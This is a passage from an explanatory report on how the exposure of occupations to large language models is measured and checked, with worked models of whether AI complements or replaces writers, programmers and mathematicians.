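The researchers tested the method in two ways, but neither test directly checks the 11.7 percent figure. They found that 85 percent of common career moves were between occupations the method treats as similar, which supports its description of human jobs but not its estimate of what AI can do. They also sorted the states into three groups by predicted exposure and again by use of Claude, and 69 percent of states fell into the same group both times, compared with about 33 percent for random sorting. That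 test used only the predictions for technology occupations, while the 11.7 percent figure depends on all the others.

### Mathematics and mathematicians

The three sets of published results put writing, programming and mathematics in three different orders.

| Measure | Writing | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for beta (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.467 | 0.623 | 0.161 |
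| Rank of the occupation (Felten and colleagues) | 138th (writers and authors) | 180th (computer programmers) | 140th (mathematicians) |
| Test score out of 100 (Jadhav and Danve) | 51.0 | 71.8 | 73.2 |

Mathematics is the most puzzling skill. It has the highest test score and the lowest coefficient, yet GPT-4 gave mathematicians a perfect exposure score. If AI could speed up everything a mathematician does, one might expect jobs that need mathematics to be highly exposed.

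O*NET's rating for mathematics covers accountants, engineers, surveyors and carpenters as well as mathematicians. A carpenter has to calculate lengths and angles but spends most of the day cutting and fitting wood. Many occupations like this pull down the coefficient on mathematics. Mathematicians are just one of hundreds of occupations in the regression, so their exposure score has almost no effect on the coefficient.

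Jobs that use mathematics vary widely in Felten and colleagues' exposure ranking. University teachers of mathematics are 61st, accountants 128th, mathematicians 140th, civil engineers 198th and mathematical technicians 295th. Even the three occupations named for mathematics span more than 200 places.

The coefficient is also too small for the skill alone to explain the mathematicians' score of 1.000. Raising the importance of mathematics from 0 to 1, the full range of its scale, adds only 0.161 to the predicted beta. The score comes mainly from the task list, whose 11 entries consist almost entirely of thinking, reading and writing.

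An occupation with fewer tasks can reach a perfect score more easily. If each task had a 95 percent chance of being E1, independently of the others, an occupation with 11 tasks would have a 57 percent chance of a perfect score. Web administrators, who have 35 tasks and a score of 0.914 in the data that Frank and colleagues use, would have only a 17 percent chance. Mathematicians may therefore be no more exposed than several occupations that rank just below them.

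The choice of raters also matters. Eloundou and colleagues based their regression on human ratings, but mathematicians' perfect alpha and beta scores come from GPT-4. The human raters thought that AI could help with all of a mathematician's work, but that much of it needed extra software. The coefficients for mathematics follow the same pattern, rising from negative for alpha to strongly positive for zeta. Most of the contradiction disappears when the regression and the scores use the same raters.

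The high test score adds little to this, because solving a mathematics problem on request is a small part of most jobs that involve mathematics. AI testing in general seems to have a similar bias. According to figures cited by Wan and colleagues, mathematics and coding take up 39.7 percent of AI benchmark effort, but the related occupations make up only 3.5 percent of American jobs.

To judge how exposed an accountant is, it's better to use the accountant's own task list than the coefficient for mathematics or the score for mathematicians. The coefficients are more useful for a job that O*NET doesn't list yet. An employer could rate how important each of the eleven skills is to the job and get a rough prediction of its exposure, but the prediction would reflect what LLMs could do in 2023.

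## Checking an exposure score: raters, weights, observed use and job data

Poor judgments make an exposure score unreliable, so the score needs checking before anyone relies on it. Changing the raters or the integration weight shows how much the score depends on its designers' choices. Comparing it with data on AI use and on jobs shows whether it predicts anything beyond the ratings themselves. The 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues do well on some of these checks and badly on others.

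### Changing the rater

Researchers now usually have an LLM rate the tasks, so the easiest check is to use a different LLM. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. The study took 44 activities from a British survey in which workers say how important each one is in their job. It combined them with 25 broad occupational groups to make 1,100 pairs, such as writing long documents in teaching jobs. Every model rated every pair under the same instructions, giving a probability for each label instead of choosing one. The threshold for exposure was a time saving of 25 percent.

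The nine models ranked the work in much the same order. The rank correlation between each pair of models, which compares only the order of the scores, was between 0.74 and 0.92. The scores themselves differed far more. One model scored fewer than 0.1 percent of British jobs above 0.5, and another scored 38 percent above it.

Suppose a strict rater gives a technical writer 0.48, an accountant 0.44 and a nurse 0.25, and a generous rater gives them 0.62, 0.55 and 0.35. Both put the jobs in the same order, but if scores above 0.5 count as highly exposed, the generous rater finds two highly exposed jobs and the strict one finds none. Ranks are safer than levels because being equally strict about every job doesn't change their order.

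The problem is worse when many jobs have similar scores. The average score across all British jobs was 0.29 with the strictest model and 0.46 with the most generous, a difference of 0.17. The standard deviation was only about 0.13 when Henseke and colleagues applied their method to an international survey, and they describe the British spread as similar. Switching models can therefore move a large part of the workforce across any fixed cutoff. Changing the threshold can too. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from 25 to 50 percent, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the ranking hardly changed.

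Henseke and colleagues also varied one part of the rating process at a time and measured how consistently it ranked the 1,100 pairs:

| What changed | Consistency of a single rating (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (same model and instructions, run again) | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |
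| Version of the model, within Google | 0.75 |

A study that gets the same answer from one model five times has tested very little. Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. Averaging the ratings from all nine models raised the consistency from 0.75 for a single rating to 0.96.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) shows the same pattern with a different kind of exposure score, which measures how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Three models rated about 17,900 tasks. The choice of model changed the level of exposure but not the broad relationship with other exposure scores.

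Ranks are less reliable for a single occupation than for broad groups. Across the nine models, media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th out of 78 British occupations, partly because the survey covered only 34 media professionals. The newer index by Mouchel and colleagues has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores across 923 occupations, but the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86. Someone advising a paralegal therefore needs to look at the paralegal's tasks.

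Adding more AI raters cannot rule out a mistake that they all share. The models learned from much the same text, including years of public debate about which jobs AI threatens, and may repeat what they learned. The nine-model index correlates about as closely with the 2023 human ratings (0.76) as with GPT-4's (0.75). This makes a bias specific to AI models less likely, but human raters follow the same debate and could share the mistake.

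### Changing the integration weight

Mouchel and colleagues counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 at five integration weights, ranging from no credit for E2 tasks to full credit. They made these counts with GPT-4's 2023 ratings and with each of two versions of their own seven-model index. In the version adjusted to Claude use, models count more if their ratings better match what people do with Claude.

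| Weight for E2 tasks | 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | New index | New index, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the share of workers who are highly exposed ranges from about 4 to 57 percent. The new index varies much less because its models used the E2 label less often. GPT-4 gave that label, or the related one for image tasks, to 41 percent of tasks, while the seven newer models gave it to 12 to 24 percent.

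The new index also counts more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings at a weight of 0, and far fewer at a weight of 1. Someone could therefore choose a weight to argue either that the 2023 ratings overstated exposure or that they understated it. A result fails this check if a reasonable change in the weight changes its main conclusion.

Using ranks doesn't completely solve the problem. The rank correlation between the 2023 ratings and the adjusted index is 0.92 at a weight of 0.5 or more, but only 0.54 at a weight of 0.

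Mouchel and colleagues consider the weight a matter of judgment, but Henseke and colleagues tried to estimate it by checking how well each type of exposure predicts whether British workers say they use AI. In their benchmark model, exposure through extra software predicted use about a third as strongly as exposure to a chatbot alone, which implies a weight of about 0.33. The estimates ranged from slightly below zero to 2.04 depending on the model, and six of the nine had a margin of error that included the usual 0.5. Even a precise estimate would describe only current use. A weight of a third might suit a study of today's workplaces, while someone planning a degree course could reasonably give full weight to software that companies are likely to build within a few years.

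For mathematicians, the weight matters a lot on the human labels and not at all on GPT-4's, which are all E1.

### Comparing the score with observed use

If the raters are right that AI speeds up a task, people should sooner or later use it for that task. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tested this with records of how people used Anthropic's model Claude in August and November 2025. Software matched each conversation to the O*NET task it most resembled. They call their measure "observed exposure" and calculate it in two steps:

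- Credit for a task = (1 if it has at least 100 work-related uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if its 2023 score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation factor
- Observed exposure of an occupation = the sum, over its tasks, of (share of working time × credit)

The automation factor is 1 if Claude does the task automatically every time and 0.5 if it only ever assists. In this invented example, the occupation has four tasks:

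| Task | Share of time | 2023 score | Work-related uses | Automation factor | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write programs | 50% | 1 | 40,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct errors | 20% | 1 | 30,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Review colleagues' work | 20% | 0.5 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Set up equipment | 10% | 0 | 500 | 0.5 | 0 |

Observed exposure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.54. Weighting the 2023 scores by time in the same way gives 0.80. Reviewing colleagues' work adds nothing to observed exposure because it has too few uses. Setting up equipment adds nothing because the 2023 raters thought AI could not help, even though 500 people asked for help with it.

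Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry workers had 67 percent. The figure for computer and mathematical occupations was 33 percent, compared with 94 percent on the 2023 scores. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory made many judgment calls, such as how much extra weight to give automated use, but they say different choices barely change the ranking of jobs.

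Usage data can contradict an exposure score, since people may use AI heavily for tasks that the raters called unexposed, or hardly at all for tasks they called exposed. Heavy use is the clearer evidence of a mistake, because low use could also come from legal limits, missing software, slow adoption or a preference for another company's AI. Observed exposure can't reveal heavy use of AI for tasks rated unexposed, because its formula counts any task with a 2023 score below 0.5 as zero. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), that rule alone excludes about 44 percent of tasks.

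Observed exposure is therefore not independent evidence that the 2023 scores are right. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, makes the same objection to a score that combines theoretical exposure with records of use.

The raw records are a better test, because they include uses that the formula discards. Only 3 percent of Claude use was for tasks that the 2023 raters had labeled unexposed, and 68 percent was for E1 tasks, which are less than a seventh of all tasks. The scores were much worse at predicting which exposed tasks people would use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks with 2023 scores of at least 0.5, where people used Claude for one task but not the other. The 2023 scores ranked the used task higher about 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, and the researchers' own indices did so 64 to 67 percent of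 the time. Both results can be true if a few heavily used tasks, such as coding, make up most of the conversations.

#### One company's users

Claude's users are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of conversations in Claude's consumer version and 52 percent in its business version, but only 3.4 percent of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations. The software also classifies the conversation, not the person, so a biologist who asks Claude to fix a script may add to the figure for programmers.

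Yin and Ogut combined the same 2023 exposure scores with different records of AI use, keeping the statistical method fixed. The estimated effect of exposure on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign changed when they switched between Claude's consumer and business versions. When they reweighted occupations to match their real shares of the workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are closer to the workforce as a whole, shrank by 42 percent.

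The same bias affects the main evidence for observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth 0.6 percentage points slower for every 10 points of observed exposure. The 2023 scores alone show no such link. Yin and Ogut's adjustment removes 45 percent of the link with observed exposure. That figure may not carry over exactly, because Yin and Ogut describe a measure weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, while the formula above ignores uses beyond the first 100. The Bureau also already allows for AI in some projections, including the one for programmers, so shared expectations may explain part of the link.

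Records of use can also miss the workers AI has replaced. A copywriter who lost her job to AI no longer appears in the data as a copywriter using AI. Yin and Ogut conclude that these records are better evidence of how AI helps the people who use it than of whom it has replaced.

Surveys avoid the platform problem because they also include people who don't use AI. In the British survey, after Henseke and colleagues accounted for age, education and other characteristics, the likelihood of using AI software in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose from 31 percent in late 2023 to 47 percent in early 2024. In the least exposed fifth it was 9 percent and then 7 percent. Exposure did not predict the use of automated machinery, as expected if the index is specific to software. About a third of the link between exposure and AI use disappeared once they accounted for other digital tools, so the index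 partly measures how much of a job is done on a computer. Surveys usually include too few people from small occupations, such as mathematicians, to check those occupations' scores.

### Comparing the score with job data

An exposure score measures only what AI could speed up, so a weak link with employment doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. Job data can test the further claim, often based on the score, that AI has already harmed exposed workers. If it has, exposed jobs should start to do worse once capable AI is available, and no other cause should explain the change equally well.

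#### Unemployment before ChatGPT

Many studies date the start of AI's effects to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Frank and colleagues checked this timing with monthly records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state, they estimated the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. They then compared the groups by average 2023 score, which ranged from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical occupations.

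Exposed workers normally have a 20 to 80 percent lower risk of unemployment. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk for the most exposed groups leveled off after the release, when AI use was growing fastest.

Interest rates are another possible explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, which may have hit office work and technology companies hardest. Frank and colleagues found a large apparent effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release, but it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates. They say their design shows when the change began but not what caused it. Because rates stayed high while AI spread, the effects of the two are hard to separate in the later years.

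They found a similar pattern in 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in the most exposed tenth of jobs, and the gap opened before ChatGPT. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so the pattern was not limited to exposed work. One result does fit an effect of AI. Graduates in more exposed jobs had higher starting pay before ChatGPT, and about 70 percent of that advantage disappeared afterward.

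New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, and someone who moves straight to a worse job never appears in the claims. The 22 groups are also too broad to isolate any of the three professions, and programmers and mathematicians share a group, so the claims data can't show whether one is doing better than the other. Employers may also have acted early on what they expected AI to do, which would make a product's release date a poor starting point.

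Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment when they used observed exposure instead. They estimate their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. They did find a 14 percent drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations, but it was barely statistically significant.

#### Pay in Britain

British pay shows why it helps to look several years back. Henseke and colleagues followed the hourly pay of about 280,000 employees from 2017 to early 2026 and compared occupations about 50 places apart on an exposure ranking from 0 to 100. From 2023 on, pay in the more exposed occupations was about 2 percent lower, relative to the less exposed ones, than in 2022. The estimate was negative and statistically significant with all nine AI raters, so it easily passes this section's first check.

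The relative pay of exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 and 2018, it was about 3 percent higher than in 2022. It fell until 2021, stayed flat until 2023 and then fell again, reaching about 4.6 percent below its 2022 level in early 2026. A study that began in 2022 would have missed the earlier fall. The later fall is steeper and came as AI use was spreading, so AI may have contributed, but nobody can tell how much from these data.

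#### Remote work

Most jobs that people can do with an LLM are also jobs they can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the 2023 exposure scores and a measure of suitability for remote work. Software developers and technical writers are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Remote work spread during the pandemic, shortly before ChatGPT, and it gives companies a separate reason to avoid hiring beginners, who are harder to supervise and train remotely.

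Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they looked at AI exposure alone, exposure two standard deviations higher predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

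The two measures are so similar that the result depends on the few occupations where they differ, such as receptionists, whose letters AI could draft but who have to be at the front desk. Random errors in the exposure scores could also make AI look less important than it is. Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and found that they would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. The simulation didn't cover non-random errors in the 2023 scores, such as those caused by their age. Stronger support comes from actual remote work, since companies and regions that advertised more of it in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors. The study covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and the researchers don't rule out large effects of AI elsewhere.

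Henseke and colleagues found the same problem in British job advertisements. Since 2022, new advertisements have fallen more in exposed occupations, whichever AI model rated the exposure. But when the researchers accounted for remote work, ratings from seven models showed a significant positive link between exposure and new advertisements, while ratings from two showed a slightly negative one. Depending on the model, a researcher who used only one could have reported that AI exposure goes with more hiring or that it makes no difference.

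Researchers still disagree about how AI has affected jobs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in exposed jobs such as software development, and Frank and colleagues note that the fall remains after accounting for remote work. Studies that ask workers about their AI use, including one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, have mostly found small effects on jobs and pay.

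### A checklist for reading a published score

1. **What did the raters assume?** *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the 2023 scores combine early-2023 technology, an American list of occupations and separate tasks, and that these limits compound one another. Using them for a British novelist in 2026 stretches all three.
2. **Is the claim about a rank or a level?** "Among the most exposed occupations" is usually safer than "80 percent exposed" or "a third of jobs are highly exposed".
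3. **How many different raters were there?** Several runs of one model count as one rater. If the claim is about a single occupation, look at its task labels as well.
4. **What happens at integration weights of 0 and 1?** If the study doesn't report this, treat any count of exposed workers as one of several possible answers.
5. **Does the score already include data on AI use?** If so, agreement with those data proves little. Check whose users they are and whether the researchers adjusted for them.
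6. **When did the trend begin?** Look for several years of data before ChatGPT.
7. **What else do exposed jobs have in common?** A study that links exposure to jobs or pay should at least account for remote work and interest rates.

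## Judging whether exposure means complement or replacement

Whether people in an exposed job gain or lose depends on how much more of their output customers buy when it gets cheaper, and on what work only they can still do. The effect of cheaper output is easiest to see in a small model.

### A small model of employment

Suppose AI makes a share s of an occupation's working time k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If one unit of output, such as an article or a software feature, used to take one hour, it now takes

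h = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

If AI doubles the speed of 60 percent of the work, s is 0.6 and k is 2, so h = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Each unit of output takes 30 percent less labor.

Now suppose that competition forces employers to pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price also falls to 0.7 of its old level. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales change by the factor h^(−e). Employment is the number of units sold times the hours each one takes, so it changes by the factor

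h × h^(−e) = h^(1 − e)

With h = 0.7 and e = 0.5, employment is multiplied by 0.7^0.5 = 0.84, a fall of about 16 percent. With e = 1.5, it is multiplied by 0.7^(−0.5) = 1.20, a rise of about 20 percent. At e = 1, the extra sales exactly offset the saved hours.

| Share sped up (s) | Speed (k) | Hours per unit (h) | Employment if e = 0.5 | Employment if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.86 | −7% | +8% |
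| 0.6 | 2 | 0.70 | −16% | +20% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.46 | −32% | +47% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.55 | −26% | +35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.19 | −56% | +129% |

More exposure makes the change bigger but doesn't affect its direction, which depends only on whether e is above or below 1.

The first row is closest to what researchers have measured at work. Exposure scores use a threshold of k = 2, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most workplace experiments found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent, compared with 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies. Models have improved since those experiments, so k has probably risen.

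When e is above 1, economists call the effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. People often cite it to predict more work for programmers, because cheaper development makes it worthwhile to build software that nobody would have paid for before. But whether demand will grow enough to outweigh the savings is an open empirical question, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026). Any estimate of e has to come from data on sales, prices or hiring.

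Evidence from single companies can make e look too high, because a company that cuts its prices also takes customers from its rivals. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Jennifer Steele and Isabella Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 companies. The third of them that spent the most on AI, about $33 per employee a month, increased headcount by 10.2 percent over two years. Steele and Cruz doubt that such modest spending caused so much growth. Even if it did, some of the new jobs may have come from taking competitors' customers.

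### What breaks the model

Prices rarely fall as much as labor hours, because wages are only part of a price. If wages make up half of it, a 30 percent saving in labor lowers the price by 15 percent. With e = 1.5, employment then falls by 11 percent, whereas it would rise by 20 percent if the price fell by the full 30 percent. To keep employment level, e would have to be about 2.2. If the employer keeps the whole saving as profit, sales don't change and hours fall by 30 percent.

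The model also treats e as fixed, but customers eventually have enough of a product. Bank tellers are the standard example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines took over part of their work, yet the number of tellers grew between 1975 and 2010 because banks opened more branches. Steele and Cruz point out that people usually leave out the end of this story, when teller jobs fell by two-thirds after customers started banking on their phones. They add that the job changed even while the occupation grew, because tellers in the new branches spent more of their time selling financial products.

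Phone banking let customers skip the teller altogether, which the model can't represent. The formula assumes that every unit sold still needs some of the worker's time, and with e above 1 it predicts that employment rises without limit as h approaches zero. But if AI does the whole job, h is zero and so is employment, no matter how much customers buy. The 129 percent rise in the table is for a job in which AI can't speed up a tenth of the work. If AI learned to do that tenth as well, predicted employment would fall to zero.

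AI can also take over a whole job for some customers before it does so for others. Suppose a quarter of an occupation's customers start using a chatbot directly. In the example with e = 1.5, employment then falls 10 percent (0.75 × 1.20 = 0.90) instead of rising 20 percent.

The model leaves out new kinds of work. *What makes new work different from more work?*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of research by David Autor and others, presents new work as a main force counteracting automation, since it creates demand for expertise that few people have yet. According to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But they also warn that the people who benefit from new expertise usually aren't the ones whose old expertise has lost its value.

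### The tasks that are left

However fast AI becomes, h can't fall below 1 − s. If AI speeds up 60 percent of the work, output per worker can rise to at most 2.5 times what it was, because the other 40 percent takes as long as before. The remaining tasks limit output, and workers who are good at them become more valuable as the other tasks get cheaper.

The harder it is for AI to do the human part of the work, the tighter the bottleneck. Steele and Cruz give the example of an analyst's office that uses ten units of software and ten units of human labor to produce ten reports, until an AI upgrade doubles the effectiveness of the software. If software and people are poor substitutes, output rises to 13.3 reports. If they are close substitutes, it rises to 14.8, and the office can also replace some of its analysts with more software. If each report needs fixed amounts of both, output stays at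 ten until the office hires more analysts. Steele and Cruz therefore expect an occupation to grow only when demand is elastic and AI is a poor substitute for its workers.

A drop in the time workers spend on a task is weak evidence that the task matters less. In the model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a worker who gets better at one task spends more time on it only if that task can substitute for the others. If the job requires a certain amount of each task, the worker finishes the improved one sooner and moves on to the rest. A programmer may write less code by hand for this reason.

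#### Checking and responsibility

AI's output often needs checking, which adds a task to the job. Suppose AI does 60 percent of the work ten times faster, but checking takes 30 percent of the time that work used to take. Then h = 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.64, compared with 0.46 without checking, and checking takes up more than a quarter of the remaining hours. The effect on employment is smaller whether employment falls or rises. At e = 0.5, it falls by 20 percent instead of 32, and at e = 1.5 it rises by 25 percent instead of 47.

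Whether AI replaces a worker depends heavily on whether the customer can check its output. A shop owner can read an AI's description of a lamp and see whether it is good enough, so the copywriter may no longer be needed. But the owner can't tell by looking whether a payment system is secure. If checking takes nearly as much expertise as doing the work, customers still need the expert.

Responsibility can keep a person in a job even when AI does the work well. Judges and paralegals both do a lot of reading and research that AI can speed up. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2024), in *What the AI revolution means for jobs, productivity and global prosperity*, think societies are very unlikely to let AI make final court rulings without supervision in the foreseeable future, so AI will probably help judges. They see a higher risk of displacement for paralegals, who have less responsibility. Responsibility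 does little to protect people who prepare decisions for someone else to sign, and if one judge can handle more cases, the court may also need fewer judges.

Bottlenecks can disappear too. Teams of a human and a computer briefly played better chess and Go than either could alone, until the programs improved so much that the human no longer helped. Autor and Thompson suggest that the same may be happening in customer service. A job that depends on one remaining human task is therefore riskier than one that depends on several unrelated tasks.

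### Removing the easy or the hard tasks

The small model holds wages fixed and treats all workers as equally able to do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) drops both assumptions. In their framework, an occupation bundles tasks that need different amounts of expertise, and a worker must be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

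If automation removes the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If automation removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. The small model leaves out these changes in the supply of qualified workers.

Their main example compares two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that used to require training, and kept counting and stocking.

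| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone. They measured a task's expertise by how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its inflation-adjusted pay rose by about 18 percent. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks, whether easy or hard, tended to shrink.

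The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because, as clerks became more productive, companies had all the bookkeeping they needed. Autor and Thompson exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that e is above 1, but they acknowledge that it is plausible. Rising pay seems to count against it, though average pay also rises when the lowest-paid clerks leave. Their data can't fully separate the two explanations, and the same problem will arise with any occupation that AI affects.

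Demand and supply can both change, so judging what has happened to an occupation requires looking at employment and pay together. The table gives the simplest interpretation of each combination of changes in employment and pay, relative to other occupations.

| Employment | Pay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand for the workers rose (complement) |
| Down | Down | Demand for the workers fell (replacement) |
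| Down | Up | AI took the easy tasks, and fewer people qualify |
| Up | Down | AI took the hard tasks, and more people qualify |

Several of these forces may act at once. A writer's fees may fall even as her occupation adds jobs, and she would reasonably feel replaced.

Whether a task is easy or hard depends on the job. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant. Basic coding is easy for a senior software engineer but is the main skill a junior one offers. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI coding tools to raise senior engineers' pay and lower entry-level pay. They think the tools may also attract more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. Early evidence on the easy tasks is consistent with the theory. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries,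 which found that pay rose slightly after ChatGPT's launch in jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed.

The effect can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems first took the thinking out of warehouse jobs, which made them easier to fill. Its robots may now take over the physical tasks and leave fewer but more technical, better-paid jobs.

### Applying the questions to writers, programmers and mathematicians

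For writers, the published labels imply that a chatbot alone could speed up at least 12 of the 16 tasks listed for creative writers. The remaining tasks include conferring with editors and attending book launches. Those tasks exist only because somebody wrote a book, so they wouldn't protect a writer whose readers were content with AI's text. The need to check AI's text doesn't protect a copywriter much either, since the client can judge the copy. Steele and Cruz use chatbots writing website copy as an example of easy substitution, and treat newsletters that need human fact-checking and editing as a middle case.

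Drafting is the hard part of a copywriter's job. If AI takes it over, more people can offer the service, and pay should fall even where demand holds up. But readers of an author with a following may want a book by that person, which AI can't supply. The same exposure score therefore suggests replacement for much commercial writing but gives little guidance about established authors.

For programmers, 15 of the 17 tasks are directly exposed, but what remains is more substantial. Someone has to find out what the client needs, review the work and answer for the system when it fails. A program that looks fine can fail months later, so clients can't check it themselves. But automated tests can do part of the checking, and AI can write and run them.

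The prediction also differs between the two official groups, computer programmers and software developers. Turning a design into working code is the hard part of a programmer's job, so AI removes much of what qualifies them for it. For developers who also design the system, AI removes one of the easier parts. Changes in demand could still raise or lower the number of jobs in either group. The developers' advantage would shrink if AI also took over design and review, which seems less far-fetched now that models finish tasks of a day or more.

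The model fits mathematicians badly. GPT-4 labelled every one of their scored tasks as exposed, so s is 1 and h is 1 ÷ k. Whether the model predicts complement or replacement then depends entirely on e, but theorems have no market price. Universities and government agencies pay mathematicians from budgets that depend on student numbers and research priorities, and faster proofs don't lead customers to order more of them.

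It is more useful to ask which tasks AI leaves to mathematicians. AI can already find difficult proofs, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so the need to check correctness protects mathematicians less than it protects developers. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, choose which problems to work on, and teach. If AI mostly did calculations and literature searches, the expertise argument would predict fewer, better-paid mathematicians. If AI takes over finding proofs, which is the hard task, the argument would instead predict more mathematicians at lower pay. A cryptographer employed to keep a system secure is also protected by being responsible for the result.

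### The IMF's complementarity index

Working through these questions for hundreds of occupations would take too long, so researchers have tried to turn them into scores. The International Monetary Fund's index, from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), estimates how likely an occupation's circumstances are to keep a human in charge. It combines 11 of the 57 "work contexts" that O\*NET rates, such as how serious the consequences of an error are, with O\*NET's "job zone", a rating from 1 to 5 of the preparation a job requires. These 12 measures form six components, and the index is the average of the components divided by 100. The scores below are for an invented copywriter.

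| Component | Ratings from 0 to 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions 60, public speaking 20 | 40 |
| Responsibility | For others' results 40, for others' health 10 | 25 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work 10, closeness to other people 30 | 20 |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors 40, freedom to decide 90, frequency of decisions 70 | 67 |
| Routine | Lack of automation 75, unstructured work 85 | 80 |
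| Skills | Job zone 4, multiplied by 20 | 80 |

The copywriter's index is 0.52. Real occupations range from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues then use the index to reduce an occupation's exposure score:

Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (index − 0.31))

The adjustment lowers the copywriter's exposure score by 21 percent and an oral surgeon's by 47 percent, the largest reduction possible. A high adjusted score means a greater risk of replacement, and clerical workers have the highest scores on average. Lawyers and telemarketers start with similar exposure, but telemarketers' scores fall less because their complementarity index is much lower.

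Pizzinelli and Tavares report that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, split roughly evenly between high and low complementarity. The dividing lines are medians across occupations, so the figures rank jobs against one another. They don't show that AI will help half of the exposed workers and replace the other half.

The index captures responsibility and some of the bottlenecks, but it doesn't measure demand or distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. It gives senior and junior workers in an occupation the same score. Some of its components also fit writing and programming poorly. Working outdoors every day would raise the copywriter's score from 0.52 to 0.59, above the median. That may make sense for a travel writer, since AI can't make the trip, but the score would rise just as much for someone who wrote advertisements outdoors. The routine component is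 based on the assumption that unstructured, creative work is hard to automate, which is less true of LLMs than of older software.

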